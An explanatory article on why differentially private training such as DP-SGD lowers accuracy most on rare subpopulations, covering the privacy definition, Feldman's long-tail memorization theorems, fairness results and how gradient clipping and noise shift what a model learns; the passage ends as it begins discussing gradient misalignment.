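# Why differential privacy harms underrepresented groups, and what that implies for training under safety constraints

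## How private training works and how unequal harm is measured

Differentially private training limits how much any single record in the training data can change a machine-learning model. This protects the people behind the records but reduces accuracy. In *Differential Privacy Has Disparate Impact on Model Accuracy*, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2019) trained a classifier of handwritten digits on data from which they had removed most of the 8s. Private training lowered accuracy from 99% to 98% on the common digit 2 and from 97% to 77% on the rare digit 8. Because 8s made up under 1% of the training images, that twenty-point drop would lower overall accuracy by less than a fifth of a point on a test set with the same mix. This raises the questions of why accuracy falls most on rare cases, and whether other limits on training, such as the penalties and filters that developers use to keep a model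 from harmful behaviour, could also weaken a model on those cases.

### Examples, losses and gradients

A training example is one record, such as an image with its label. A model uses a large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to turn an input into a prediction. The loss measures how bad the prediction is on one example, and training adjusts the parameters to make the average loss small.

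To find parameter values that give a low loss, the training program computes gradients. The gradient for an example is a vector with one number per parameter. It points in the direction that raises the loss on that example fastest, and its length reflects how steep the rise is. A small step in the opposite direction lowers the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard method, averages the gradients of a small random batch of examples, moves the parameters a small step in the direction opposite the average, and repeats this thousands of times.

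### Why a guarantee is desirable

That procedure does not stop a model from memorizing its training examples. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes how attackers with only query access have extracted hundreds of verbatim training sequences from language models, some of them rare and sensitive. According to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), estimates of the share of training sequences that language models memorize range from 0.1% to 10%.

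That range is wide partly because memorization is hard to establish. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) describes a procedure that extracted a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky from the model Llama 2 13B. The same procedure also extracted a remark that a basketball player made in 2026, long after the model's training data ended. A verbatim match is therefore not enough to prove memorization, which means that the model does better on an example because the example was in its training data.

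Removing names from a dataset does not make it anonymous. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (Cyffers, 2025) cites Latanya Sweeney's finding that ZIP code, birth date and sex together uniquely identified 87.1% of respondents in the 1990 US census.

### The definition

Differential privacy limits in advance how much any record can matter, whatever the attack. Take a randomized training procedure M and two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one of them contains one extra example. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible outcomes,

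Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ exp(ε) · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

An outcome here is a trained model. D and D′ can swap places, so the bound holds in both directions. Epsilon (ε), the privacy budget, limits the ratio of the two probabilities, and a smaller value means stronger privacy. Delta (δ) is a small allowance for failure, which practitioners usually set below one divided by the number of examples (Demelius, Kowald and colleagues, 2025, *Private and Fair Machine Learning*).

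If we ignore δ, one person's record can make any outcome at most 2.7 times as likely as it would otherwise be at ε = 1, 7.4 times at ε = 2 and nearly 3,000 times at ε = 8. This also limits an attacker trying to tell whether a certain record was in the data. *Practical Bayes-Optimal Membership Inference Attacks* (2025) shows that an attacker who starts at even odds can be at most 1/(1 + exp(−ε)) confident after seeing the model, which is 73% at ε = 1, 88% at ε = 2 and 99.97% at ε = 8.

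Taken literally, ε = 8 allows an attacker to be nearly certain whether someone's data was used in training. Many published experiments use budgets of about that size, but they give more protection than the figure suggests, because the bound covers the worst case over all procedures with the same ε and δ. Gomez, Kulynych and colleagues (2025), in *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning*, calculated the exact protection in one private training run. An attack that wrongly flagged 10% of non-members could correctly flag at most 61% of members. The limit calculated from the run's (ε, δ) pair alone would have been 99.95%.

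A survey technique from 1965 also helps show what different values of ε mean. Respondents to a sensitive yes-or-no question flip two coins in private, which leaves the recorded answer true three times in four. Cyffers points out that this corresponds to ε = ln 3, or about 1.1. If there are 3,790 possible answers instead of two, as in her example of choosing an emoji, the same three-in-four chance of a true answer requires an ε of about 9.3. *How to DP-fy ML* (2023), a practical guide, treats the guarantee as strong for ε up to 1 and reasonable for ε up to 10. Above 10, it advises against relying on the guarantee alone.

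Strong privacy greatly reduces a model's accuracy. Cyffers compares accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph-recognition test: around 90% for the best non-private model and 39.2% for a fully private one at ε = 8. Noise in published statistics can also harm small populations, as *Advancing Differential Privacy* (2023) notes, but the subject here is trained models.

### DP-SGD, step by step

Differential privacy has a property called composition: when a procedure consists of many private steps, the whole is private too, with a budget that one can calculate from the parts. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, used this to make SGD itself private. Noise added only to the finished model would have to cover the worst conceivable influence of a record, and that much noise would ruin the model. Their algorithm, DP-SGD, controls the influence at every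 step instead:

1. Draw a random batch. Each of the N examples enters with probability L/N, so the batch holds L examples on average.
2. Compute the gradient g of each example in the batch separately.
3. Clip each gradient to a maximum length C, the clipping bound, by replacing g with g / max(1, ‖g‖/C), where ‖g‖ is the length of g.
4. Sum the clipped gradients.
5. Add Gaussian (bell-curve) noise to every coordinate of the sum, with standard deviation σC. The number σ is the noise multiplier.
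6. Divide by L to get a noisy average.
7. Move the parameters a small step against that average.
8. Update the running total of privacy spent, and stop when it reaches the budget.

If C is 1, a gradient of length 0.5 passes through unchanged, while a gradient of length 10 is shortened to 1 and keeps its direction. After clipping, adding or removing any one example changes the sum by at most C, so noise proportional to C can hide whether that example was included. Without clipping, no fixed amount of noise would be enough, because a gradient can be arbitrarily long. A lower C requires less noise but distorts more gradients.

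The bookkeeping method used in step 8 can make a large difference to the total ε. Abadi and colleagues give the example of a run with 10,000 steps, batches of 1% of the data, σ = 4 and δ = 0.00001. The best general theorem of the time gave a total of ε ≈ 9.34. Using their method, the moments accountant, they proved a total of about 1.26 for the same run.

DP-SGD uses the same clipping threshold C and noise multiplier σ for every example and no information about groups, but its effects can still differ by group. *Differential Privacy in Two-Layer Networks* (2026) traces the difference to the size of a group's features, the clipping of its gradients and its share of the data.

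### Subpopulations and the long tail

"Group" in this literature often means a sex, a race or a class label, but the theory needs a more general definition. *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) models each class as a mixture of subpopulations, which are sets of examples that resemble one another. Pictures of birds, for instance, divide by species, angle, and whether the bird is in foliage, in the sky or close to the camera. Subpopulations need not match any category a person would name, because they depend on how the learning algorithm represents its inputs.

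A few subpopulations are common and many are rare. Each rare subpopulation contributes very little data, but together they form a long tail that makes up a substantial share of the dataset. Feldman gives an example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, in which the nth most common subpopulation is 1/n as frequent as the most common. About 17% of the examples would then each be the only one from its subpopulation. A model's overall accuracy therefore depends substantially on the tail, much of which lies outside the demographic groups that fairness studies usually measure.

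### Measuring the harm to a group

The simplest measure is accuracy by group, the share of a group's test examples that the model gets right. On its own it cannot isolate the effect of privacy, which takes a comparison between two models. Esipova, Ghomi and colleagues (2022), in *Disparate Impact in Differential Privacy from Gradient Misalignment*, define the quantities that many later studies use:

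- privacy cost of a group = its accuracy under the non-private model − its average accuracy under private models
- privacy cost gap = the absolute difference between two groups' privacy costs
- excess loss of a group = its average loss under private models − its loss under the non-private model

The averages are taken over the randomness of private training, since two runs with identical settings give different models. In the digit experiment, private training lowered accuracy by 20 points on the 8s and 1 point on the 2s, a gap of 19. Disparate impact here means that private training lowers accuracy more for one group than for another. The gap between groups can also be measured in excess loss, which Esipova and colleagues call "excessive risk". Excess loss is better suited to mathematical analysis than accuracy because loss changes smoothly as the parameters change, while accuracy changes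 only when a prediction flips.

Accuracy estimates for small groups are imprecise. If a test set holds 100 members of a group and the model gets 80 right, the standard error is four points, so a three-point drop in accuracy from private training could easily be chance. The result can also depend on the measure. Demelius and colleagues found that private training widened the gap between men and women in accuracy on the Adult income data, but not the gap in AUC, a score for how well a model ranks positive cases above negative ones.

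People discussing private training often conflate three complaints: that a group already had worse accuracy, that it loses more accuracy under private training, and that its data get weaker protection. Xu, Du and Wu (2020), in *Removing Disparate Impact of Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent on Model Accuracy*, report figures that distinguish the first two. They trained income classifiers on Adult, a US census dataset, at ε = 3.1 and on a Dutch census at ε = 2.66. The table compares their results with Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's results on digits.

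| Data and group | Examples | Accuracy without privacy (%) | Accuracy with privacy (%) | Privacy cost (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits: 2 | about 6,000 | 99 | 98 | 1 |
| Digits: 8 | 500 | 97 | 77 | 20 |
| Adult: men | 30,527 | 76.10 | 68.70 | 7.40 |
| Adult: women | 14,695 | 91.17 | 88.36 | 2.81 |
| Dutch census: men | 30,273 | 80.13 | 64.79 | 15.34 |
| Dutch census: women | 30,147 | 77.44 | 72.78 | 4.66 |

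On the Dutch data, the non-private model was slightly less accurate for women, but private training reduced accuracy for men by more than three times as much, leaving them eight points behind women. On Adult, men were the majority and already had lower accuracy under the non-private model, yet they still lost more. Being rare, having low accuracy without privacy, and losing the most accuracy from privacy often occur together, as with the 8s, but none of them implies the others. If a study reports only the private model's accuracy by group, readers can't tell which of the three it has found.

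Weaker privacy protection is a separate harm. Developers calculate the ε they report as if every example's gradient reached the clipping bound at every step. Examples with shorter gradients have less influence on the model, so they get more privacy than the reported ε guarantees. *Individual Privacy Accounting for Differentially Private Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yu, Kamath and colleagues, 2022) estimated a separate ε for each example in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and found values from 1.0 to 7.8. The average ε was 44.2% higher for cats, the class with the lowest accuracy, than for automobiles, the class with the highest. All the cat pictures still had the promised level of privacy, but many automobile pictures had considerably more.

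Some authors use "privacy cost" for this kind of exposure. In *Privacy Cost as Equity Input*, Naidu (2026) uses the term for the information that leaks about a group, and estimates it from how much better the model does on the group's training examples than on its test examples. In COMPAS, a dataset for predicting re-arrest, he found that African-Americans had both greater exposure and worse predictions. Esipova and colleagues use "privacy cost" to mean only lost accuracy.

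Private training tends to make privacy risk more equal between groups but accuracy less equal. *On the Fairness of Privacy Protection* (2025) reports that differences in privacy risk between groups shrink as the privacy guarantee gets stronger. *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* (2026) tested how well an attacker could tell from machine-written text whether a subgroup's records had helped to train the generator. On one clinical corpus, without private training, the attack scored 0.77 for patients with at least eight co-existing illnesses and 0.64 for records chosen as outliers, where 0.5 is chance. With private training, scores for such rare records fell to between 0.53 and 0.66 across the corpora and privacy budgets tested. A rare group can therefore gain the most protection from private training while losing the most accuracy. According to Yu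 and colleagues, giving the group's examples more weight in training to improve its accuracy would widen the disparity in privacy again.

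## Theorems on what a private learner must lose on rare cases

Feldman's theory of the long tail implies that part of the loss on rare groups would remain even with a better private algorithm than DP-SGD. On some kinds of data, every algorithm with a strong enough privacy guarantee loses accuracy, and it loses most where examples are scarce. The theory starts from the question of why accurate models memorize so much in ordinary training.

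### Why accurate models fit examples that look useless

Deep image classifiers typically fit 95 to 100% of their training examples, even when they get only 50 to 80% of test examples right. They fit even outliers and mislabeled pictures, although an outlier seems useless for classifying future pictures. Feldman attributes this to our inability to tell from a dataset how common each rare subpopulation is.

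Suppose one of n training pictures shows a bird from an unusual angle. Learning its label will improve the model's accuracy if similar pictures make up about 1/n of those it later classifies, but will probably make no difference if they are far rarer. An algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from one picture, so it can learn the useful rare examples only by fitting the useless ones too.

In one of Feldman's examples, half of the data comes from subpopulations that each have frequency 1/n, and the other half from much rarer ones that each have frequency 1/n². Each subpopulation has one of two labels, and nothing predicts which. An algorithm that knew the frequencies could ignore all the rarer subpopulations and lose at most 1/n in accuracy. Without that knowledge, an algorithm that fits only half of the dataset loses more than 13 percentage points of accuracy.

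### The cost of leaving an example unfitted

The formal model has N subpopulations, each with a single label. Their frequencies come at random from a list, so a learner may know how many rare subpopulations to expect but not which ones they are. A singleton is an example that is the only one from its subpopulation. Feldman proved that

expected error ≥ lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of singletons the model gets wrong

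The lowest achievable error belongs to the best possible algorithm with the same data, which still has to guess about subpopulations that the data missed. The quantity τ₁ is the price of each unfitted singleton:

τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] / E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

Here α is the frequency of a randomly chosen subpopulation and E is the average over that choice. The chance that a subpopulation of frequency α appears exactly once among n examples is proportional to α(1 − α)^(n−1), and the formula averages α using those chances as weights. So τ₁ is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that has appeared exactly once. A model that gets the subpopulation wrong loses that much accuracy.

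In Feldman's example with 50,000 subpopulations and 50,000 examples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, five times the frequency of the rarest subpopulation (about 0.09/n). Singletons make up 17% of the data, so getting all of them wrong would lower accuracy by 0.17 × 0.47, or about 8 percentage points. A model that guesses among ten classes gets a tenth of them right by chance, which reduces the loss to about 7 points, in addition to an unavoidable error of about 15%. With two classes, the loss is about 4 points and the unavoidable error about 8.5%.

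The loss comes from subpopulations with a frequency near 1/n, which are rare enough to appear only once in the dataset but common enough to appear again later. If every subpopulation is instead either common or vanishingly rare, τ₁ is negligible and a model can ignore its singletons with almost no loss, even if there are many of them.

Two extensions bring the model closer to real data. If some labels are wrong, failing to fit a singleton still adds error, but less of it. The added error is proportional to how much likelier the singleton's observed label is than any other. Since real photographs almost never repeat exactly, Feldman also treats subpopulations as clusters of similar inputs, in which fitting one example changes predictions for the rest of its cluster. He proved this for certain linear classifiers, and it is a plausible assumption for deep networks.

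### Why privacy prevents the fitting

A model can get a singleton right in two ways: it can infer the label from the other data, or it can memorize the label. Feldman defines the memorization of example i by algorithm A on dataset S as

mem(A, S, i) = Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S] − Pr[h(xᵢ) = yᵢ when A trains h on S without example i]

where h is the trained model, xᵢ the input and yᵢ its label. If a model would get the example right 10% of the time without having trained on it and 95% of the time after doing so, the memorization is 0.85. Any method that caps this number, including regularization and model compression, leaves more singletons wrong and so pays the price τ₁ more often.

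Differential privacy imposes such a cap. Let q be the probability of the most likely label for x, given everything else in the data. Feldman's Theorem 4.8 states that, averaged over the possible labels y,

Pr[h(x) = y] ≤ e^ε · q + δ

If a model trained without the example (x, y) predicts y on x with probability at most q, then a model trained with it does so with probability at most e^ε q + δ, because differential privacy limits how much one example can change the probability of any outcome. This limit applies to every variant of DP-SGD. Feldman proved it for a guarantee much weaker than full differential privacy, one that protects only each example's label and only against someone who sees a single prediction.

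The same theory gives different losses for different groups. With ten equally likely classes, limiting an algorithm's memorization to 0.5 has the same effect on singletons as label privacy with ε = ln 6 (about 1.8), because both allow at most a 60% chance of a correct prediction. The table gives the lowest achievable error and the extra error for three groups.

| Group | Subpopulations | Examples | Lowest achievable error | Extra error from limited memorization |
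|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.018 | at least 0.015 |
| Small | 5,000 | 10,000 | 0.113 | at least 0.035 |
| Large but more varied | 25,000 | 50,000 | 0.107 | at least 0.031 |

If the large and small groups share one dataset of 60,000 examples, the small group loses more than twice as many points of accuracy as the large one. But the small group starts with six times the error, so its error rises by about 30%, while the large group's rises by more than 80%. Studies could therefore reach opposite conclusions about which group is harmed more, depending on whether they measure the loss in points or the relative increase in error.

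The more varied group has as many examples as the large one but loses twice as much, because its examples fall into five times as many subpopulations. Groups with the same number of examples can therefore lose different amounts under private training.

### Where the bound stops

Theorem 4.8 gives no useful bound once e^ε · q reaches 1. With ten equally likely labels, that happens at ε = ln 10, about 2.3. The next table shows the theorem's upper bound on the chance of predicting a singleton correctly when all labels are equally likely and δ is negligible.

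| Possible labels | ε = 1 | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | Limit disappears at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | no limit | no limit | no limit | no limit | 0.7 |
| 10 | 27% | 74% | no limit | no limit | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7% | 5.5% | no limit | 6.9 |
| 50,000 | 0.005% | 0.015% | 0.1% | 6% | 10.8 |

Many published experiments use ten classes or fewer and an ε of about 8, so the theorem does not explain their results. The census experiments of Xu and colleagues, with two labels and an ε of around 3, are also well outside its range. The theorem fits the task of predicting one of 50,000 words less well than the vocabulary size suggests, because words are far from equally likely. If the context makes the best guess right one time in ten, the limit again disappears at an ε of 2.3.

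The bound also weakens quickly as a subpopulation gains examples. With ℓ examples, the relevant privacy budget is ℓε, so for ten labels the bound no longer imposes a limit once there are three examples at ε = 1, or 24 at ε = 0.1.

Differential privacy can still limit how well a model learns singletons at privacy budgets where the bound in Theorem 4.8 is vacuous. In the run that Gomez and colleagues analysed, a membership attack with a 10% false-alarm rate could detect at most 61% of members. Suppose an attacker guesses that a singleton was in the training set whenever the model labels it correctly. With ten equally likely labels, a model that never saw the singleton is right 10% of the time, so this attack has a 10% false-alarm rate. A model from that run that did see the singleton could therefore be right at most 61% of the time.

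A more serious limitation is the assumption that the rest of the data does not reveal the rare label. If q is close to 1, a private model can get a singleton right without memorizing anything. Pretraining on public data may bring q close to 1. A network trained on millions of public photographs may place an unusual bird near other birds, so that the private data need only supply their label. We can't tell from the theory how often this happens, since q depends on the data and on the model's earlier training.

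### Tests of the long-tail theory

Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, tested whether memorized examples help. Measuring memorization directly would require millions of training runs, because the network would have to be retrained without each example in turn. Instead, they trained 2,000 ImageNet models, each on a random 70% of the data, and compared the models trained on a given example with those trained without it.

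About 32% of the ImageNet training examples had memorization of at least 0.3. Removing all of them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 points, while removing a random 32% lowered it by about 2.6. The memorized examples therefore contributed more to accuracy than average, even though they included many outliers and mislabeled pictures. The difference is under one point, so the evidence is modest.

The theory also predicts that some test examples depend on one particular memorized training example, the only representative of their subpopulation. Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class in which the training image had memorization of at least 0.25 and its presence raised the chance of a correct answer on the test image by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs on ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images, and 1,298 of those test images depended on a single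 training image. In most pairs, the two images look alike. But the 1,462 images are only 2.9% of the test set, so this method detects only a small part of the tail. Memorization mattered much less on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, as expected for data with little variety and thousands of examples per class.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, repeated the removal test on language tasks with DistilBERT, a pretrained language model. On SST-2, a set of film-review sentences labeled positive or negative, removing the most memorized 30% of the training sentences lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, compared with 0.70 for a random 30%. The memorized sentences tended to be mixed reviews, such as a negative one that opens with praise. Atypical examples therefore remained useful even though the model began with general knowledge of English and Zheng and Jiang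 retrained only its top layers. Pretraining may well have made these examples less useful, but the study included no comparison without it. The memorization scores are also less trustworthy than those from retraining because they were approximated with influence functions. Usynin, Knolle and Kaissis (2023), in *SoK*, a review of memorization research, report that in deep networks such scores often correlate poorly with the effect of actually removing an example.

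None of these experiments used private training. The closest link to privacy is work by Carlini, Erlingsson and Papernot that Feldman cites. They ranked images by the strictest privacy level at which a model still classified them correctly. As privacy became stricter, the first images that models misclassified were outliers and atypical cases.

*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (Li, Luo et al., 2025) separates three things that researchers often lump together: classes with few examples, valid but atypical examples within a class (a lobster half hidden by clutter), and errors (a crab labeled "lobster"). Feldman's argument for fitting both atypical examples and errors depends on errors being uncommon. Where errors are common, limiting memorization may do some good.

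The theory may understate what a learner must retain. According to a summary by Li and colleagues, Brown and colleagues proved that for certain tasks a near-optimal model must contain almost all the information in the singletons in its training data, not just their labels. The proof relies on rather extreme data, and nobody knows how far it applies to ordinary datasets.

Memorized examples can also help with cases unlike any in the training data. Zhou, Ma and Ge (2025), in *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition*, studied a linear model in which each example combines a few features and some features are very rare. They proved that a model that fits its training data can predict accurately on a combination of t rare features, even if each appeared only once and no two appeared together. The expected squared error grows only in proportion to t and to the noise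 in the labels. If the labels have no noise, the error approaches zero as the training set grows.

Zhou and colleagues then trained neural networks to add up the three digits in a row of handwritten images, and inserted characters from other alphabets that each appeared exactly once. Networks that had memorized these characters could add up test rows containing two of them. Networks did much worse if strong weight decay (a penalty on large parameters) had kept them from memorizing, or if they processed the three images as one picture instead of reading each separately. Zhou and colleagues did not test private training, but if it has the same effect as weight decay here, losing one rare example also means losing every combination that includes it, which Feldman's formula leaves out.

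### Can a private model be fair?

Feldman's theorems concern how much accuracy a model loses when it is trained privately. Others have asked whether a private model can treat groups equally. In *On the compatibility of privacy and fairness*, Cummings, Kimpara and colleagues (2019) required a classifier to have exactly the same rates of false positives and of false negatives in two groups. They found cases in which no private algorithm can guarantee this, even one with full knowledge of the population.

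The obstacle is easiest to see when δ = 0. If a private algorithm can produce a model from one dataset, it must then have a nonzero chance of producing that model from any other dataset of the same size. An algorithm that must always be exactly fair can therefore produce only models that are fair on every possible population. In the worst cases, the only such models give everyone the same answer.

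This result comes more from requiring exact fairness than from requiring privacy. The same work proves that a private learner can be approximately fair with high probability, and gives an efficient algorithm that also keeps useful accuracy. In *Differentially Private Fair Learning*, Jagielski, Kearns and colleagues (2018) designed two private algorithms that aim for equal error rates across groups. The trade-off between accuracy, privacy and fairness is milder when the model may use group membership when making predictions.

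Sanyal, Hu and Yang (2022), in *How unfair is private learning?*, allow δ above zero and study long-tailed data. In their model, a few large subpopulations form the majority, and N tiny ones together form a minority that makes up a share p of the data. They measure unfairness as the minority's error minus the overall error.

Their first theorem shows that for ε below 1.11 and δ below 0.01, there are long-tailed distributions on which a private learner has an overall error under 2.5% yet does at least 50 points worse on the minority. But the theorem assumes that the learner never errs on a subpopulation with two or more examples. No learner that private can strictly meet this condition when labels are uncertain, because changing the labels of a subpopulation's only two examples would have to flip the learner's prediction with certainty, which the privacy guarantee rules out.

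The second theorem assumes only a low error rate on subpopulations that appear often enough, but the lemma behind it is more useful. If a subpopulation appears fewer than (ln 2)/ε times and δ is small, a private learner gets it wrong with probability above (1 − q)/3, where q is again the probability of the most likely label. At ε = 0.1 and with ten equally likely labels, the error rate is above 30% for subpopulations with up to about six examples. At ε = 1, the lemma covers only subpopulations missing from the data.

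A simple algorithm from the same work illustrates the mechanism. It flips each binary label at random with probability 0.475, which gives ε = 0.1, and then takes a majority vote within each subpopulation. This applies the coin-flip survey technique to training labels. The noise averages out in a subpopulation with more than 6,000 examples, so the error is at most 5%. If a subpopulation has only one example, the error is 47.5% because the vote consists of a single noisy label.

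Sanyal and colleagues also proved that extremely strict privacy closes the gap, because the learner then does as badly on the majority as on the minority. Their experiments on CIFAR-10 and a table of law-school records showed both patterns. The gap was small at very low ε, where the models were poor, but among models with reasonable accuracy, stricter privacy widened it.

This work measures unfairness as the gap between groups under the private model, not as the amount by which privacy widens that gap. This limits what one can conclude from it, because when the tail is long, many minority subpopulations never appear in the data, and a non-private model would get those wrong too. Feldman's bound avoids the problem by comparing against the best achievable error.

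The other point is that rarity alone does not determine the harm. In their experiment on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with yes-or-no attributes such as hair colour, they used eleven attributes to divide the photographs into subpopulations. Private training greatly increased the gap for the small ones. When they chose eleven other attributes, which produced subpopulations of nearly the same sizes as before, the gap did not grow. A possible reason, based on Feldman's theory, is that the model may have been able to learn the labels of the unharmed subpopulations from other photographs, but nobody checked this.

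### What private training gives in return

Memorization, averaged over a dataset, equals the gap between a model's accuracy on training data and its accuracy on new data. A limit on memorization therefore forces the two closer together, and Kulynych, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *What You See is What You Get*, turned this into a benefit. They proved that private training ensures distributional generalization: for any score between 0 and 1 that one can compute from a model and an example, the expected average on the training data is close to the expected average on new data. The score can be overall accuracy, but also errors within one group or robustness to corrupted images. The difference is at most

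(e^ε − 1 + 2δ) / (e^ε + 1)

With negligible δ, this is 0.05 at ε = 0.1, 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2, so the guarantee, like Feldman's, is weak at common privacy budgets. In practice, the effect also appears at budgets where the guarantee is weak. When they trained models on CelebA, the gap between training and test accuracy for the worst-served group was smaller at stricter privacy levels.

This is consistent with the theorems on unavoidable loss, because limiting memorization can close the gap between a group's training and test accuracy just by lowering training accuracy, leaving the model equally bad on both. This still helps developers, who can see the group's poor performance during training and act on it. Ordinary networks often fit a small group's training examples almost perfectly and then fail on new ones, so giving the group more weight in training changes little.

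Kulynych and colleagues tested this by making DP-SGD draw examples from small groups more often. On CelebA, with ε between 2 and 12, the accuracy gap between groups fell by 40 to 60 points, while overall accuracy fell by about 8 points. Blond men, the worst-served group, are a single known group whose photographs have much in common, unlike thousands of subpopulations with one example each.

On iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs, the method also narrowed the gap, but overall accuracy fell sharply, probably because the smallest group was tiny. Sampling its few examples very often increases their privacy risk, so keeping ε fixed requires more noise for everyone.

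## How clipping and noise change what a model learns

Feldman's theorems give no useful limit at the privacy budgets used in many experiments. Much of the harm at those budgets probably comes from how DP-SGD clips gradients and adds noise to them. A small worked example shows how this can disadvantage a rare group.

### A batch of 100 examples

Suppose a model has two parameters and a batch contains 98 majority examples, each with gradient (0.5, 0), and 2 minority examples, each with gradient (0, 25). The two groups' gradients affect different parameters. The minority gradients are much longer because the model still fits those examples badly.

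The gradients add up to (49, 50), about 46 degrees from the majority's direction, so an ordinary SGD step would change both parameters by about the same amount. A clipping bound of 1 leaves the majority gradients unchanged but shrinks each minority gradient to (0, 1). The sum becomes (49, 2), only about 2 degrees from the majority's direction, because clipping has cut the minority's contribution to the step by a factor of 25.

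DP-SGD then adds noise to each coordinate of the sum. With a noise multiplier of 0.8, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.8. The majority's signal of 49 is about 61 standard deviations, while the minority's signal of 2 is only 2.5.

A higher clipping bound reduces clipping, but the noise grows in proportion to the bound. The table shows the same batch at four bounds.

| Clipping bound | Sum after clipping | Angle from majority direction | Noise per coordinate | Majority signal-to-noise | Minority signal-to-noise |
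|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (49, 1) | 1° | 0.4 | 122.5 | 2.5 |
| 1 | (49, 2) | 2° | 0.8 | 61 | 2.5 |
| 5 | (49, 10) | 12° | 4 | 12 | 2.5 |
| 25 | (49, 50) | 46° | 20 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The minority's signal-to-noise ratio is the same at every clipping bound in the table. When a group's gradients all point the same way and clipping shortens every one of them, the ratio equals the number of the group's examples in the batch divided by the noise multiplier, which is 2/0.8 for the minority here. Raising the bound restores the direction of the step, but only by making the majority's signal as noisy as the minority's.

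### What one private step costs a group

Tran, Dinh and Fioretto (2021), in *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization under the Fairness Lens*, derived a formula for these effects in a general model. They compared a group's expected loss after one private step with its expected loss after one ordinary step, and split the difference, which is the group's excess loss from that step, into two terms:

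clipping term = η⟨gₐ, g − ḡ⟩ + (η²/2) × (E[ḡ_Bᵀ Hₐ ḡ_B] − E[g_Bᵀ Hₐ g_B])

noise term = (η²/2) × s² × Tr(Hₐ)

Here η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. The average gradient is gₐ for group a and g for the whole dataset, and ḡ is the dataset average after clipping. The subscript B marks the same averages over a random batch, and E is the average over batches. Hₐ is the Hessian of the group's loss, the matrix of second derivatives that describes its curvature, and the trace Tr(Hₐ) sums that curvature over all parameters. The noise in the averaged gradient has standard deviation s, which is σC divided by the batch size. The formula is an approximation that works best for small steps.

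The first part of the clipping term usually matters most. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, so this part measures how much clipping reduces the step's improvement for group a. In the example batch, clipping changes the average gradient from (0.49, 0.50) to (0.49, 0.02). A step would lower the minority's loss by about 12.5η without clipping but only 0.5η with it, which is 96% less. The majority's loss falls by about 0.245η in both cases.

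The noise term depends on curvature. Random noise is as likely to push a parameter up as down. If the loss were a straight slope, the effects of these pushes would cancel on average. If the loss curves upward like a bowl, a push in either direction from the bottom raises it, and raises it more in a narrow bowl than in a wide one. The same noise therefore increases the loss more for a group whose loss curves more steeply.

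The trace matters because DP-SGD adds noise to every parameter, including those irrelevant to a group. The digit classifier that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained had 431,000 parameters. With noise of 0.8 in each coordinate, the noise vector has a length of about 525, while the sum of 256 gradients clipped to length 1 has a length of at most 256.

Tran and colleagues point out that the clipping bound determines which term dominates. Raising the bound from 1 to 25 in the example removes the clipping term but multiplies the noise term by 625, because the noise term grows with the square of the bound. Halving the learning rate leaves the noise term summed over all steps about the same. It cuts the term to a quarter at each step, but the model then needs about twice as many steps, and at a fixed privacy budget the noise variance has to rise in proportion to the number of steps.

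### Which examples are vulnerable

For simple classifiers, we can calculate which examples have long gradients and which have high curvature. Suppose a linear classifier turns an input X into a list of class probabilities f, and let Y be a list with a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. The length of the gradient is the length of f − Y times the length of X. The trace of the Hessian, which measures curvature, is proportional to the squared length of X times (1 − Σfₖ²), where fₖ is the probability of class k.

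The gradient and the curvature both depend on the size of the input. Doubling every number in an input, with the predicted probabilities unchanged, doubles the gradient and quadruples the curvature. On three datasets, Tran and colleagues found that groups with larger inputs tended to have greater excess loss. They also found a correlation between input size and gradient size in a small neural network, though it weakened during training as the gradients shrank.

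The factor (1 − Σfₖ²) measures closeness to the decision boundary, where the model's answer changes from one class to another. With two classes, it is 0.5 for an example the model rates at 50–50 and about 0.02 for one it rates at 99–1. Noise therefore harms the borderline example about 25 times as much. This makes sense because a slight shift of the boundary can flip a borderline answer but not a confident one.

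The same formulas imply that clipping does more harm to groups of examples that the model confidently misclassifies, while noise does more harm to groups near the decision boundary. When the model is confident and wrong, f − Y is as long as it can be, so the gradient is long and clipping shortens it most. But the curvature is low, because the example lies far from the boundary, on the wrong side. A borderline example has a gradient about half as long, but its curvature is much higher, so noise affects it more.

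Tran and colleagues also proved that clipping harms one group more than another if the first group's average gradient exceeds a threshold, which rises with the clipping bound and with the other group's gradient. Their proof assumes a smooth, convex loss (shaped like a single bowl), a small learning rate and little variation between batches. Neural networks do not have convex losses. Clipping can also do more harm to one group when the condition is far from met. A group with 2% of the data would need gradients much longer than 25 to meet it, so the minority in the example batch does not, yet clipping plainly harms that minority.

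### Shorter steps and turned steps

Clipping can change the average gradient's length, direction, or both. Esipova and colleagues argue that the change in direction, which they call gradient misalignment, causes most of the unequal harm.

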